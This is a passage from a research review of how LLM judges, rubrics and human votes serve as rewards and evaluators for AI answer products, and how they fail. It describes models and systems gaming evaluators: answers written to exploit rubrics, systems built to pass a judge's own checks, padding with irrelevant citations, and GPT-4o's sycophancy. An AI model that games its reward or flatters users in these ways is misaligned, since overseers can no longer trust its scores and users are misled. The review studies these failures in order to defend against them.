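With the weighted sum, the score on the detailed criteria rose by 5.5 points while the score on the physicians' criteria fell by more than half. Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score recovered slightly more.

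These results show that adding up the scores for the criteria causes some of the harm. But they leave about two-thirds of the loss in medicine unexplained, so the criteria could also be at fault. In science, changing only how the scores were combined recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. Replacing the criteria with broader ones, each with a condition that cancels its credit, recovered 7.5.

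A developer can test for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The same experiments are a reason for caution about judging without a rubric. Two judges without a rubric compared the trained models with the untrained ones. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, but in science they reached opposite conclusions. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of science pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%.

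### Can a language model write the criteria?

Search services receive too many different queries for people to write a rubric for each, so a language model usually has to do it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much accuracy this loses by giving the same judges criteria from different writers. They used 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer or sounded more confident. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Scale AI's study, chose the better answer 52.0% of the time with no rubric, 56.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 84.7% with one written by people. Across seven judge models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written criteria than with the model's own.

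The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, since the researchers chose hard ones. Still, it shows that a capable judge can be close to guessing if it has to work out the criteria itself. Generating more rubrics or revising them several times barely helped.

The generated criteria were worst when the honest response was to point out a problem with the question. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate.

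Good criteria didn't remove all the judge's errors either. In some cases, the judge noted that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) studied this problem in a setting much closer to search. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a question with a small set of documents that can't support the definite answer the question asks for. A good answer has to explain what is missing or in conflict. For each task, the researchers prepared a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

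The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

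One task required a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, so they gave no basis for any number. The generated rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full marks on that point for "0.0%". The designed answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, this kind of exploitation succeeded against 8% of the rubrics from the best of eleven models, Claude Opus 5, and 26% of those from the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the rates ran from 36% to 98%. When the researchers turned the certificates into rubrics, none of the 45 were exploited, so good criteria for these tasks are possible. But the researchers also used the certificates to decide which answers were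 violations, so the result is less independent than it looks.

Detailed criteria can even make exploitation easier. A generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as "state the threshold" specifies exactly which unsupported claim the policy should make. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes an automatic rubric writer, also warns in its instructions that checking only whether something is present can reward made-up content and punish an answer that admits a gap. Telling the model to reward faithful use of the evidence isn't enough. With an instruction like that, the rates on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

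The exact exploitation rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificates. The researchers changed only that model and kept the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. No independent person settled the disagreements among the three models.

Most policies aren't designed to exploit a rubric, so Qin and colleagues also tried a milder test on 18 of the hard tasks. A model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and the judge used a generated rubric to pick the best. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest. On the other 13, the judge never picked a dishonest answer. Overall, 28% of the chosen answers violated the certificate, compared with 44% for random choice. Even an exploitable rubric can therefore improve a choice among a few ordinary answers.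 But reinforcement learning applies much more optimization pressure than picking one answer from five, and the researchers didn't train a model on these rubrics.

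## Do the scores still mean anything once the product is built around the judge?

Developers can find a fault in the judge or its criteria only with an evaluation that doesn't share the fault. Many published results lack one. RedNote, for example, scored SearchLLM in its offline table with the same reward system it had used to train the model. When developers build or train a system with parts of its own evaluator, its scores can rise by more than its quality does, which researchers call circularity. Unlike reward hacking, circularity can occur even when the product has improved, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the gain is real.

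*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by how well their words match the query. If evaluators defined the relevant pages as the ten that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would take that score seriously. The same mistake is harder to notice with LLM judges, because a product and its judge can share parts without anyone planning it.

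### How circularity arises without cheating

The product and the judge may run on the same base model. Language models tend to prefer text that resembles their own, a tendency that *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* calls LLM narcissism. Valence, which makes AI coaching software for workplaces, found that this preference made its coaching look more effective than people judged it to be. It now uses separate models to write and score the conversations, and calibrates the scores against human labels.

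A judge's prompt can also end up inside a product. Researchers publish their prompts so that others can reproduce the results, and a developer who needs a citation check may copy a good one. The product then deletes the sentences that the judge would have marked down. Public rubrics can have a similar effect if developers train on them and then test the product on rubrics that the same model wrote in the same way.

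A model may be able to guess the nuggets even if they are kept secret. If asked what a good answer about a weedy lawn should contain, most language models would probably list a suitable herbicide, when to apply it and how to prevent new weeds. Those are three of the five gold nuggets in the earlier example.

### UMBRELA as both judge and component

The researchers who used UMBRELA to rank the TREC 2024 search systems found that its ranking closely matched the human one (tau of 0.89), and concluded that its ratings could replace human ones for this purpose. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Clarke's team had entered the same evaluation with a system designed to exploit an LLM judge. The team pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o rate them, and then had a language model compare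 the best ones in pairs. The system came fifth in UMBRELA's ranking and 28th in the human one. UMBRELA also runs on GPT-4o, but the team used a rating prompt from earlier research, so it didn't need UMBRELA's exact instructions to get the higher rank.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team built the judge into its system. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's ratings and ranked the re-sorted systems twice, once with those ratings and once with human ones. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings. A dash marks a figure they don't report.

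| Systems compared | As submitted | Re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Later papers quote different figures from this study because it contains two analyses. The 0.51 for the top 20 comes from the systems as submitted, few of which included an LLM judge, so it mostly reflects how hard it is to separate good systems. The 0.63 and 0.38 come from the simulation. Comparing the two columns within a row best shows the effect of circularity. Among the top 60, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and people ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

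Circularity may not explain the whole drop. Sorting every system's results by the same ratings makes the systems more alike, which would make them harder for any evaluator to rank. People had also rated results for only 27 queries, and the −0.40 for the top five comes from only ten pairs of systems. UMBRELA ranked seven of those pairs in the opposite order from people.

The scores are clearer evidence. Clarke and Dietz measured each list with NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. After UMBRELA re-sorted the lists, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's ratings, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ratings. A list sorted by UMBRELA is in the order UMBRELA rates best, so on its ratings the list can lose points only for good passages the system never retrieved.

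In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) raises the related objection that a model supplying the correct labels also sets a ceiling on performance. If a search system correctly ranks a useful page highly but the judge has underrated that page, the system loses points. A system that is better than the judge can therefore score lower than one that copies it.

But re-sorting the systems' results by UMBRELA also consistently raised their scores on human ratings. In a second entry, Clarke's team used an LLM relevance judge to re-sort the results of the track's baseline system, which moved it from ninth to fourth in the human ranking. A developer would be right to add this step, but would then need to measure the result with something other than UMBRELA.

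### Three kinds of inside knowledge

UMBRELA rates pages, not answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when developers build a system around a judge that rates whole reports. Their judge was Auto-ARGUE, which several of them had helped create. It uses Llama 3.3 70B to check whether each sentence covers a gold nugget and whether the cited document supports it.

The test used 19 report requests from TREC 2024 and a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had read the relevant documents and written about 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model. The researchers chose this collection for that reason, because a system can more easily reproduce nuggets that a language model first suggested.

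They built a system called Crucible, which also runs on Llama 3.3 70B and imitates the judge's method:

1. A language model writes its own nuggets for the request, as questions with answers.
2. It looks through the top 20 retrieved documents for passages that answer each question and turns them into self-contained sentences.
3. Crucible picks the most promising sentences for each nugget and assembles them into a report, citing the document that each one came from.

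One request was about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. Crucible generated a question about how many cases the defendant, Bayer, had lost. Its answer sentence also covered an assessor's question about what the lawsuits alleged. Another Crucible question, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson, matched one of the assessors' nuggets.

The researchers tested three kinds of inside knowledge: what the judge measures, the prompts it uses and the gold nuggets. The table's first row compares Crucible with GINGER, a similar system designed for a different TREC track. The next three rows show the percentage change in score from the basic version of Crucible.

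| Inside knowledge | How Crucible used it | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge measures | Built reports from nuggets and cited sentences | 16% to 100% higher than GINGER's |
| Citation prompt | Deleted sentences that failed the judge's citation check | Citation support up 18% to 20% |
| Nugget prompt | Deleted sentences that failed the judge's nugget check | Nugget density up 11% to 140%, relevant sentences up 3% to 7% |
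| Gold nuggets | Used them in place of its own | Nugget recall up 44% to 59% |
| Prompts and gold nuggets | Combined these methods | All four measures at 0.97 to 0.99 |

The comparison with GINGER is the weakest evidence, because the two systems differ in more than what their developers knew about the judge. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Crucible's lead over GINGER on the same collection as evidence that Crucible is a better system. The judge's scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with the lead coming from what Crucible's developers knew about the judge.

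Knowing the prompts had a smaller effect than knowing the nuggets. The filters only delete sentences, so they generally lowered nugget recall while raising the other measures. Deleting sentences whose source passage didn't cover a nugget raised citation support by 24% to 33%, more than the citation filter did.

The near-perfect scores are a worst case, because the researchers gave Crucible the whole answer key to simulate a system that could guess every nugget. Suppose a product has the five gold nuggets for the lawn query. It can write one sentence for each and keep trying until every citation passes the judge's own check. All four measures then equal 1. The answer may be good, since a person chose those five facts as important. But the score is no longer evidence that the product can identify the important facts itself, which it must do for every query without an answer key.

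Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements. They compared two reports written for the same request, the first from the basic system and the second from a version that used both the prompts and the nuggets, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in the second report more faithful. That is very little evidence, since they compared reports for only one request and had built the system themselves. They still recommend that future systems adopt the citation filter.

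### What people thought of the same reports

TREC 2025 provided new requests and more human assessments. In RAGTIME, a track on writing reports from news in several languages, the citation filter raised Crucible's Auto-ARGUE score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. All versions with the filter scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG Track, where NIST's assessors checked citations by hand, versions of Crucible had a weighted precision of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that they had exposed a weakness in the judge.

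This comparison isn't fair, because the two tracks used different requests, documents and scoring rules. In the RAG Track, for instance, Upadhyay and colleagues describe assessors who read only the first document cited for each sentence and could give half credit.

The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* makes a better comparison possible, because it gives scores from both Auto-ARGUE and human assessors for the same short reports. Its measure is sentence support, the share of sentences that every cited document fully supports. The track received ten sets of reports from Crucible, each from a different version of the system. These are some of the results:

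| System | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible, version that people scored highest | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Crucible, version that the judge scored highest | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Crucible, apparently without the citation filter | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Baseline from the track's organisers | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| NC State University's best system | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The judge scored both Crucible and NC State's system much higher than people did. Eight of the ten Crucible versions scored 0.92 to 0.96 with the judge and 0.52 to 0.64 with people, with gaps of 0.29 to 0.41. The gap for NC State's system was 0.42. Much of Crucible's inflated score therefore probably comes from the judge scoring all systems too high, and a large gap between judge and human scores isn't enough to show circularity.

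Circularity better explains why the judge had trouble telling the eight versions apart. A filter that uses the judge's own prompt removes most of the errors the judge can detect, so we would expect the versions to differ mainly in errors it can't. The judge's scores for them differed by only 0.04, while the human scores differed by 0.12. The version that people scored highest came seventh with the judge, so a developer who used this judge to decide which version to launch would have picked the wrong one.

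The filter also seems to have made a real improvement, though a smaller one than the judge measured. The version in the third row has a judged score of 0.83, the same score that *Insider Knowledge* reports for Crucible without the filter. A version with a nearly identical name scored 0.95 with the judge and 0.54 with people. If the two versions differ only in the filter, it raised the judge's score by 0.12 and the human score by 0.05.

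People also gave Crucible, which was designed to exploit the judge, the four highest sentence-support scores in the track. When a product is built around a judge, a higher score from that judge can reflect progress, gaming or both, and only an independent assessment can show how much of each there was.

Because of an error in distributing the work, human assessors never labelled 7,961 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and documents, so GPT-5 Mini labelled them instead. The track's organisers found that the model was very strict, so the human scores, which include its labels, are probably somewhat too low. The organisers also conclude that citation accuracy is close to a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. That conclusion fits the judge's scores much better than the human ones, which never exceeded 0.64.

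### Blind evaluation and secret nuggets

The most direct safeguard is blind evaluation, in which developers don't know which model is the judge or what its prompt says. This conflicts with the custom of publishing prompts and test data so that others can check the results. Dietz and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict with shared platforms that run evaluations without revealing the test material. The TREC track Auto-Judge already uses such a platform, TIRA, and its tests include Dietz and colleagues' attacks on Auto-ARGUE.

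A company that makes an answer product usually also owns the judge, so it would have to hide the evaluation from its own training team. Even then, some information would leak. If the team tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best hidden score, it has selected partly for whatever the hidden judge overrates. The company would need to replace the test queries from time to time, or use the hidden score only for final decisions.

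Secret nuggets protect an evaluation only if they are hard to guess. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* proposes measuring this by asking a language model to predict the nuggets, then replacing the real ones with the predictions to see whether the ranking of systems changes. Nuggets that a model drafted are especially likely to be guessed. In the TREC 2025 RAG Track, several models proposed nuggets and assessors then edited them, so a product that runs on one of those models might produce many of the same ones.

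### Held-out judges

Developers can also reserve a model, or a whole family of models, only for evaluation. Li and colleagues found some evidence that this helps when they had language models write nuggets for the RAGTIME requests. Ten of the systems they compared used Crucible, which runs on Llama. When Llama wrote the nuggets, those ten got highly inflated scores, and the ranking of all the systems had a tau of only 0.319 with the ranking from human-written nuggets. The tau of 0.734 given earlier for this comparison came from nuggets written by Claude.

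The benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues noticed that Llama's nuggets were less tailored to the person making the request, so they may have been worse to begin with. Compared with rankings in which people had also checked the reports for nuggets, both sets had the same tau, 0.505. Claude's nuggets did clearly better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems, where they scored 0.383 to Llama's 0.287.

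Models from different companies may also share biases, because their training data overlap. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends having several models vote and leaving out any related to the system being evaluated. The automatic relevance ratings that agreed well with people's rankings in the TREC 2025 RAG Track came from five models combined. But the search systems weren't built around those models, so this doesn't show that the agreement would hold for systems that were. A policy can also fool a judge it wasn't trained against, as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did with GPT-4.1.

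### Checking whether the judge still works

People still have to check that all of these safeguards work. Canva, which makes design software, tests its search engine with documents and queries that a language model generates. Each query has one correct document, which is known in advance, so no judge has to decide what is relevant. The search engine itself contains no language model. Canva then tests promising changes on real users.

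Few search queries have a single correct answer, so makers of answer products have to compare their judge's scores directly with people's. The comparison has to include systems that contain an LLM judge. UMBRELA's judgments agreed well with people's on systems that mostly didn't contain one, but that didn't guarantee agreement on systems that did. Clarke and Dietz expect agreement to fall further as developers build judges into their products in more sophisticated ways than simple re-sorting.

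Developers can test the judge before those products exist. Dietz and colleagues suggest applying an attack like Crucible's to the output of many current systems, then having people and the judge rank the results. For an answer product, this could mean filtering every version's answers with the judge's citation prompt and checking whether the judge can still identify the version people prefer. If it can't, the developer knows before training that the judge will stop being a useful test once the product has learned from it.

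## Would human preferences be a better target?

A developer who distrusts LLM judges could train on people's preferences instead, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. But people express preferences in different ways. A user may vote for an answer, a trained rater may score it, and an expert may check its sources before judging it. What users do next, such as clicking a link or searching again, also gives some evidence of their preferences.

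### What each kind of preference can see

| Kind of preference | What it can take into account | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| User's vote | What the user wanted and how the answer reads, but the sources only if the user opens them | Almost nothing on a popular service |
| Trained rater's score | The guidelines, the answer and often the sources, but not what the user had in mind | Wages, training and sometimes days of waiting |
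| Expert's verdict | Knowledge of the subject and, if there is time, the sources | About $23 to $47 to compare three reports |
| Behavior | What the user did next, but not why | Almost nothing once the product is live |

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, paid an average of $31 an hour, compared long, cited reports that answered research questions, mostly in computer science. Ranking three reports took them 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes if they also assessed the relevance, coverage and citations of each one. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the quicker method costs about $8 a pair. At that price, having experts label the 35,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled for RAG-Reward would cost nearly $300,000. Having them judge answers during reinforcement learning would cost far more, since DR Tulu's policy generated 256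 new answers at every step.

Cost also limits how much trained raters can check. Systems in the TREC 2024 RAG Track could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, but Thakur and colleagues could afford to have assessors read only the first one.

### What swayed voters in Search Arena

Researchers can collect human preference votes in large numbers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people asked their own questions and saw answers from two anonymous AI search models side by side. From March 18 to May 8, 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 of these paired conversations and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries. Only 19.3% of their requests were for simple facts, and most of the others were for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

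The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate what made an answer more likely to win. They added a term for each feature of interest:

P(A beats B) = σ( strength of model A − strength of model B + coefficient × difference in the feature )

A positive coefficient means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, after allowing for how good the two models were overall. The last column below shows how often an answer would win if it were one standard deviation ahead on the feature and the models were equally strong. This assumes that the researchers measured differences in standard deviations, as is usual in this kind of analysis.

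| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims that their citation contradicts | Not significant | – |

Voters preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

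The evidence on irrelevant citations is weaker than the evidence on the number of citations. The researchers had to download the cited pages to check them, so they checked citations in only about 800 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. If it often confused supporting and irrelevant citations, the coefficients for the two would look more alike than they should. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were also loosely related to the claim, so a reader could have found them useful.

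The coefficients are also correlations. An answer with more citations may cover more ground, and voters may have liked it for that reason. The effect also varied with the type of question, and was largest for analysis and not significant for practical guidance, which would include the lawn query.

Voters also tended to favor answers that cited technology sites, community sites and social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. That isn't necessarily a mistake. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred the answer that cited a news outlet, which had more recent information than Wikipedia.

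### What a reward model would learn from these votes

A reward model that learned the citation coefficient exactly would add 0.209 to an answer's score for every standard deviation of extra citations.

Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers about the pros and cons of nuclear energy. Two have a typical number of citations, and the reward model scores them 0. The other two have one standard deviation more citations and score 0.209. The mean and standard deviation of the four scores are both about 0.10, so GRPO gives the first two answers an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of +1. The policy learns only to add citations from this group, even though the extra citations change a voter's choice only about 5% of the time.

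The policy can add citations by finding more pages that support its claims or by citing pages it has already retrieved that don't support them. The second is much easier, and according to the voters' coefficients, an irrelevant citation counts 96% as much as a supporting one. The reward model couldn't learn to distinguish irrelevant citations from supporting ones, because the votes it learns from barely distinguish them.

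Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so nobody has measured how much a policy trained on one would pad its answers with citations. But such a reward wouldn't discourage padding until the extra citations made the answer worse in a way voters noticed.

### Researchers are harder to impress

The voters in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paid more attention to whether the citations were relevant. Most of the analysis covers 102 researchers who compared answers to scientific questions. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The platform has now collected more than 20,000 votes. The coefficient was only 0.039 for the number of citations, compared with 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones, so a reward model trained on these votes might learn to penalize padding with irrelevant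 citations.

Expertise may be only part of the reason for the difference. Both models in a SciArena comparison received the same retrieved papers, and the platform removed most of the formatting from their answers, so voters had fewer superficial differences to react to.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. Variety is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. For example, an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2.0 for variety. Citing one of those papers five times and the others once doubles the number of citations but lowers the score to 1.55.

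The researchers preferred answers with more variety and fewer citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training, the effects were larger: variety raised the chance by 11.7 points and citations lowered it by 6.5. These annotators also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

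Zhao and colleagues had found a slightly positive effect for the number of citations in much the same data. The sign probably changed because Hou and colleagues also accounted for variety and differences in content. The Search Arena coefficients might change too if someone reanalysed those votes the same way.

Citation counts can still sway scientific readers. When evaluators in *OmniScientist* (2025) compared literature reviews, a large gap in the number of citations was almost decisive in favour of the review with more. This is partly reasonable, because a review that cites only five papers has probably left out important work. But reviews that analysed fewer papers in more depth also tended to lose.

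### How thumbs-up data helped spoil an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem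 worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

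OpenAI used the same kind of feedback in both training and testing the model. Thumbs ratings are among the measures it uses when it tries out a model on users, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Training and evaluating a product with the same LLM judge is circular in the same way.

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from the other changes, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy it caused. ChatGPT also does much more than search. In an answer product, the closest equivalent to sycophancy might be accepting a false assumption in the user's question. Someone who asks why vinegar kills weeds but spares grass may give a thumbs up to a confident explanation, even though vinegar can damage both.

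### How AI labels compare with human ones

The best-known early comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), found that reinforcement learning on AI labels and on human labels led to comparable performance in summarising text and in helpful and harmless conversation. Training on AI labels could improve a supervised fine-tuned model even when that same model had produced the labels. Using a language model's scores directly as the reward worked better than first training a reward model on its labels. But these tasks didn't require a model to find sources and cite them.

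More recent studies of cited answers compare human and judge labels directly, without training a model on each. Zhao and colleagues had language models choose between the answers in 2,000 pairs that researchers had already voted on. Hwang and colleagues had a judge score the reports that their experts ranked. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) describe narrower tests, in which judges classified citation problems or decided whether a source supported a claim.

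| What people and judges decided | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Which scientific answer is better (SciArena) | 82% | 65.1% for the best judge |
| Which research report is better, or whether they tie | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Whether the citations fully support a claim in a report | – | 69% |
| Which of a report's citations support the claim | – | 75% |
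| What kind of citation problem an answer has | At least 0.81 (alpha) | 0.79 to 0.88 (kappa) |
| Whether a source supports a claim | 87.8% | 80.4% to 95.0% |

Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, so those figures aren't percentages. The rows also differ in their labels and samples, but judges generally agreed with people more often about citations than about which answer was better. A better model can't explain the higher agreement in *Verified Misguidance*, because its judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o that matched TREC assessors on only 56% of labels. Clearer categories may have helped, since TREC's "partial support" label leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

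The 55.0% figure understates how much the experts agreed. If one expert preferred a report and the other called it a tie, Hwang and colleagues counted that as a disagreement. Giving such cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. Several of the six systems that produced the reports were also similar in quality, and agreement was higher among three systems that differed more.

The judge agreed more with people who knew a subject fairly well than with people who knew it deeply. Its overall score matched experts' preferences 65.0% of the time when they assessed reports on existing questions near their field, and 57.3% when they wrote their own questions about topics they knew intimately. The two tests used only 20 and 25 questions, so the difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that the judge can estimate a general researcher's opinion of a report but can't yet assess it like a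 specialist.

Some disagreements between the experts and the judge had no clear right answer. The researchers showed experts the judge's reasons in cases where the two had disagreed about whether part of a report was relevant. The experts insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of these cases. In the rest, they adopted the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative, although reading the reasons may have swayed them.

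### Judges without the sources have their own citation biases

Replacing voters with a judge doesn't help much if the judge can't read the sources either. Hou and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same pairs of answers that people had compared, without the cited papers. On the SciArena pairs, increasing the variety of an answer's citations by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the models judged, compared with 1.8 points when people did. In the smaller set, people penalized citations that didn't match the reference list, but none of the models did so to a significant degree.

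The researchers then altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text alone. Putting in wrong years or scrambling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Plausible wrong years lowered it more than future years, which are obviously impossible. Swapping the links, so that titles pointed to the wrong papers, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Yet a wrong link is probably worse than a wrong year for a reader who wants to check a claim.

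A policy trained on these judges' labels could learn to write a tidy, varied reference list, and one trained on Search Arena votes could learn to write a long one, without either having to learn to cite pages that support its claims.

### What behavior can and can't show

User behavior comes from people trying to get something done, not grading an answer, and it reflects real needs, including those of people who would never bother to vote. Because it doesn't come from a language model, it can also reveal a problem that two related judges both miss.

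Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that the company uses people's interactions, their feedback and human reviews to develop and improve generative AI in Search. This could mean using them in training, in launch decisions or in both. In an interview quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Robby Stein Names 5 SEO Factors For AI Mode*, Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, said the signals include offline human evaluations of answers, thumbs ratings, and whether users come back and use the product more.

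Stein also warned that any one of these signals "can lead you astray". People may use a product more when it isn't working, because they have to keep trying. Google therefore measures repeated searches for the same thing and treats them as a sign of failure. RedNote likewise counted fewer repeat searches as an improvement in its live test.

But someone who reads that a herbicide is safe for their lawn may stop searching even if the advice is wrong, because the grass won't turn brown until days later. Someone who got a good answer might search again to compare prices or learn more. A service can try to identify these follow-up searches by checking whether the second query asks for the same thing, but then its measure depends on how well it recognises a repeated question.

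User behavior is also hard to use directly in training. GRPO needs scores for several answers to the same query, and a user normally sees only one of them. A developer could train a model to predict how users would react to the others, but that would be another reward model, and it would learn to reward confidence if users tend to stop searching after a confident answer.

User behavior is more useful for comparing two versions of a product than for scoring single answers, because a developer comparing versions can average over thousands of users.

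### Which questions to ask people

A judge that reads the sources is probably better than a casual voter at deciding whether a page supports a claim. Search Arena's voters gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones, whereas the judges in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* agreed with human annotators on at least 80% of claims. This comparison is indirect because neither study tested voters and judges on the same answers. Thakur and colleagues rechecked cases where trained assessors disagreed with GPT-4o, and their results suggest that even trained assessors can be less reliable than a judge.

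Only the user can say whether an answer met their need. When experts reviewed 100 Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, not counting ties. Some of the votes they disagreed with were probably careless, but others would have reflected things the experts couldn't know. For example, a user asking about a weedy lawn might have a dog and not want to use chemicals.

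Votes also show what people want from answers to different kinds of questions. Search Arena's users generally liked long answers, but the coefficient for length was less than half as large when they asked for a simple fact. A developer could use this to set a different length limit for each type of question, without training the policy on the votes.

People also have to decide how much each quality matters. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. Using a single reward requires choosing a balance between such readers' priorities, and an LLM judge has no special authority to make that choice.

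*DSArena* (2026), which covers AI agents that analyse data, suggests that a reward could use human preferences to score usefulness and clarity, and automated checks or LLM judges to score correctness. In 500 comparisons, people more often chose reports with richer visuals, while LLM judges gave more credit for statistical support and formal checks. For a search answer, users could decide whether it was clear and the right length, and a judge with the retrieved pages could check the citations. The signals would need to be weighted carefully because, as the GPT-4o episode shows, a new signal from users can weaken one that was preventing a problem.

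Combining user ratings with judge scores still misses errors that come from the cited pages. If a gardening site recommends a herbicide that kills the grass, an answer that repeats the advice can get high ratings from both the user and the judge. Someone who knows about herbicides has to catch the mistake, and experts are expensive, so a developer can afford to have them check only a small sample of answers.

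## Which safeguards have been shown to help?

Experts can check only a few answers, so most protection against reward hacking has to come from the training process. Researchers have tried removing criteria at random, adversarially testing the criteria before training, updating them as the policy improves, and sending hard cases to a better judge.

### Removing criteria at random

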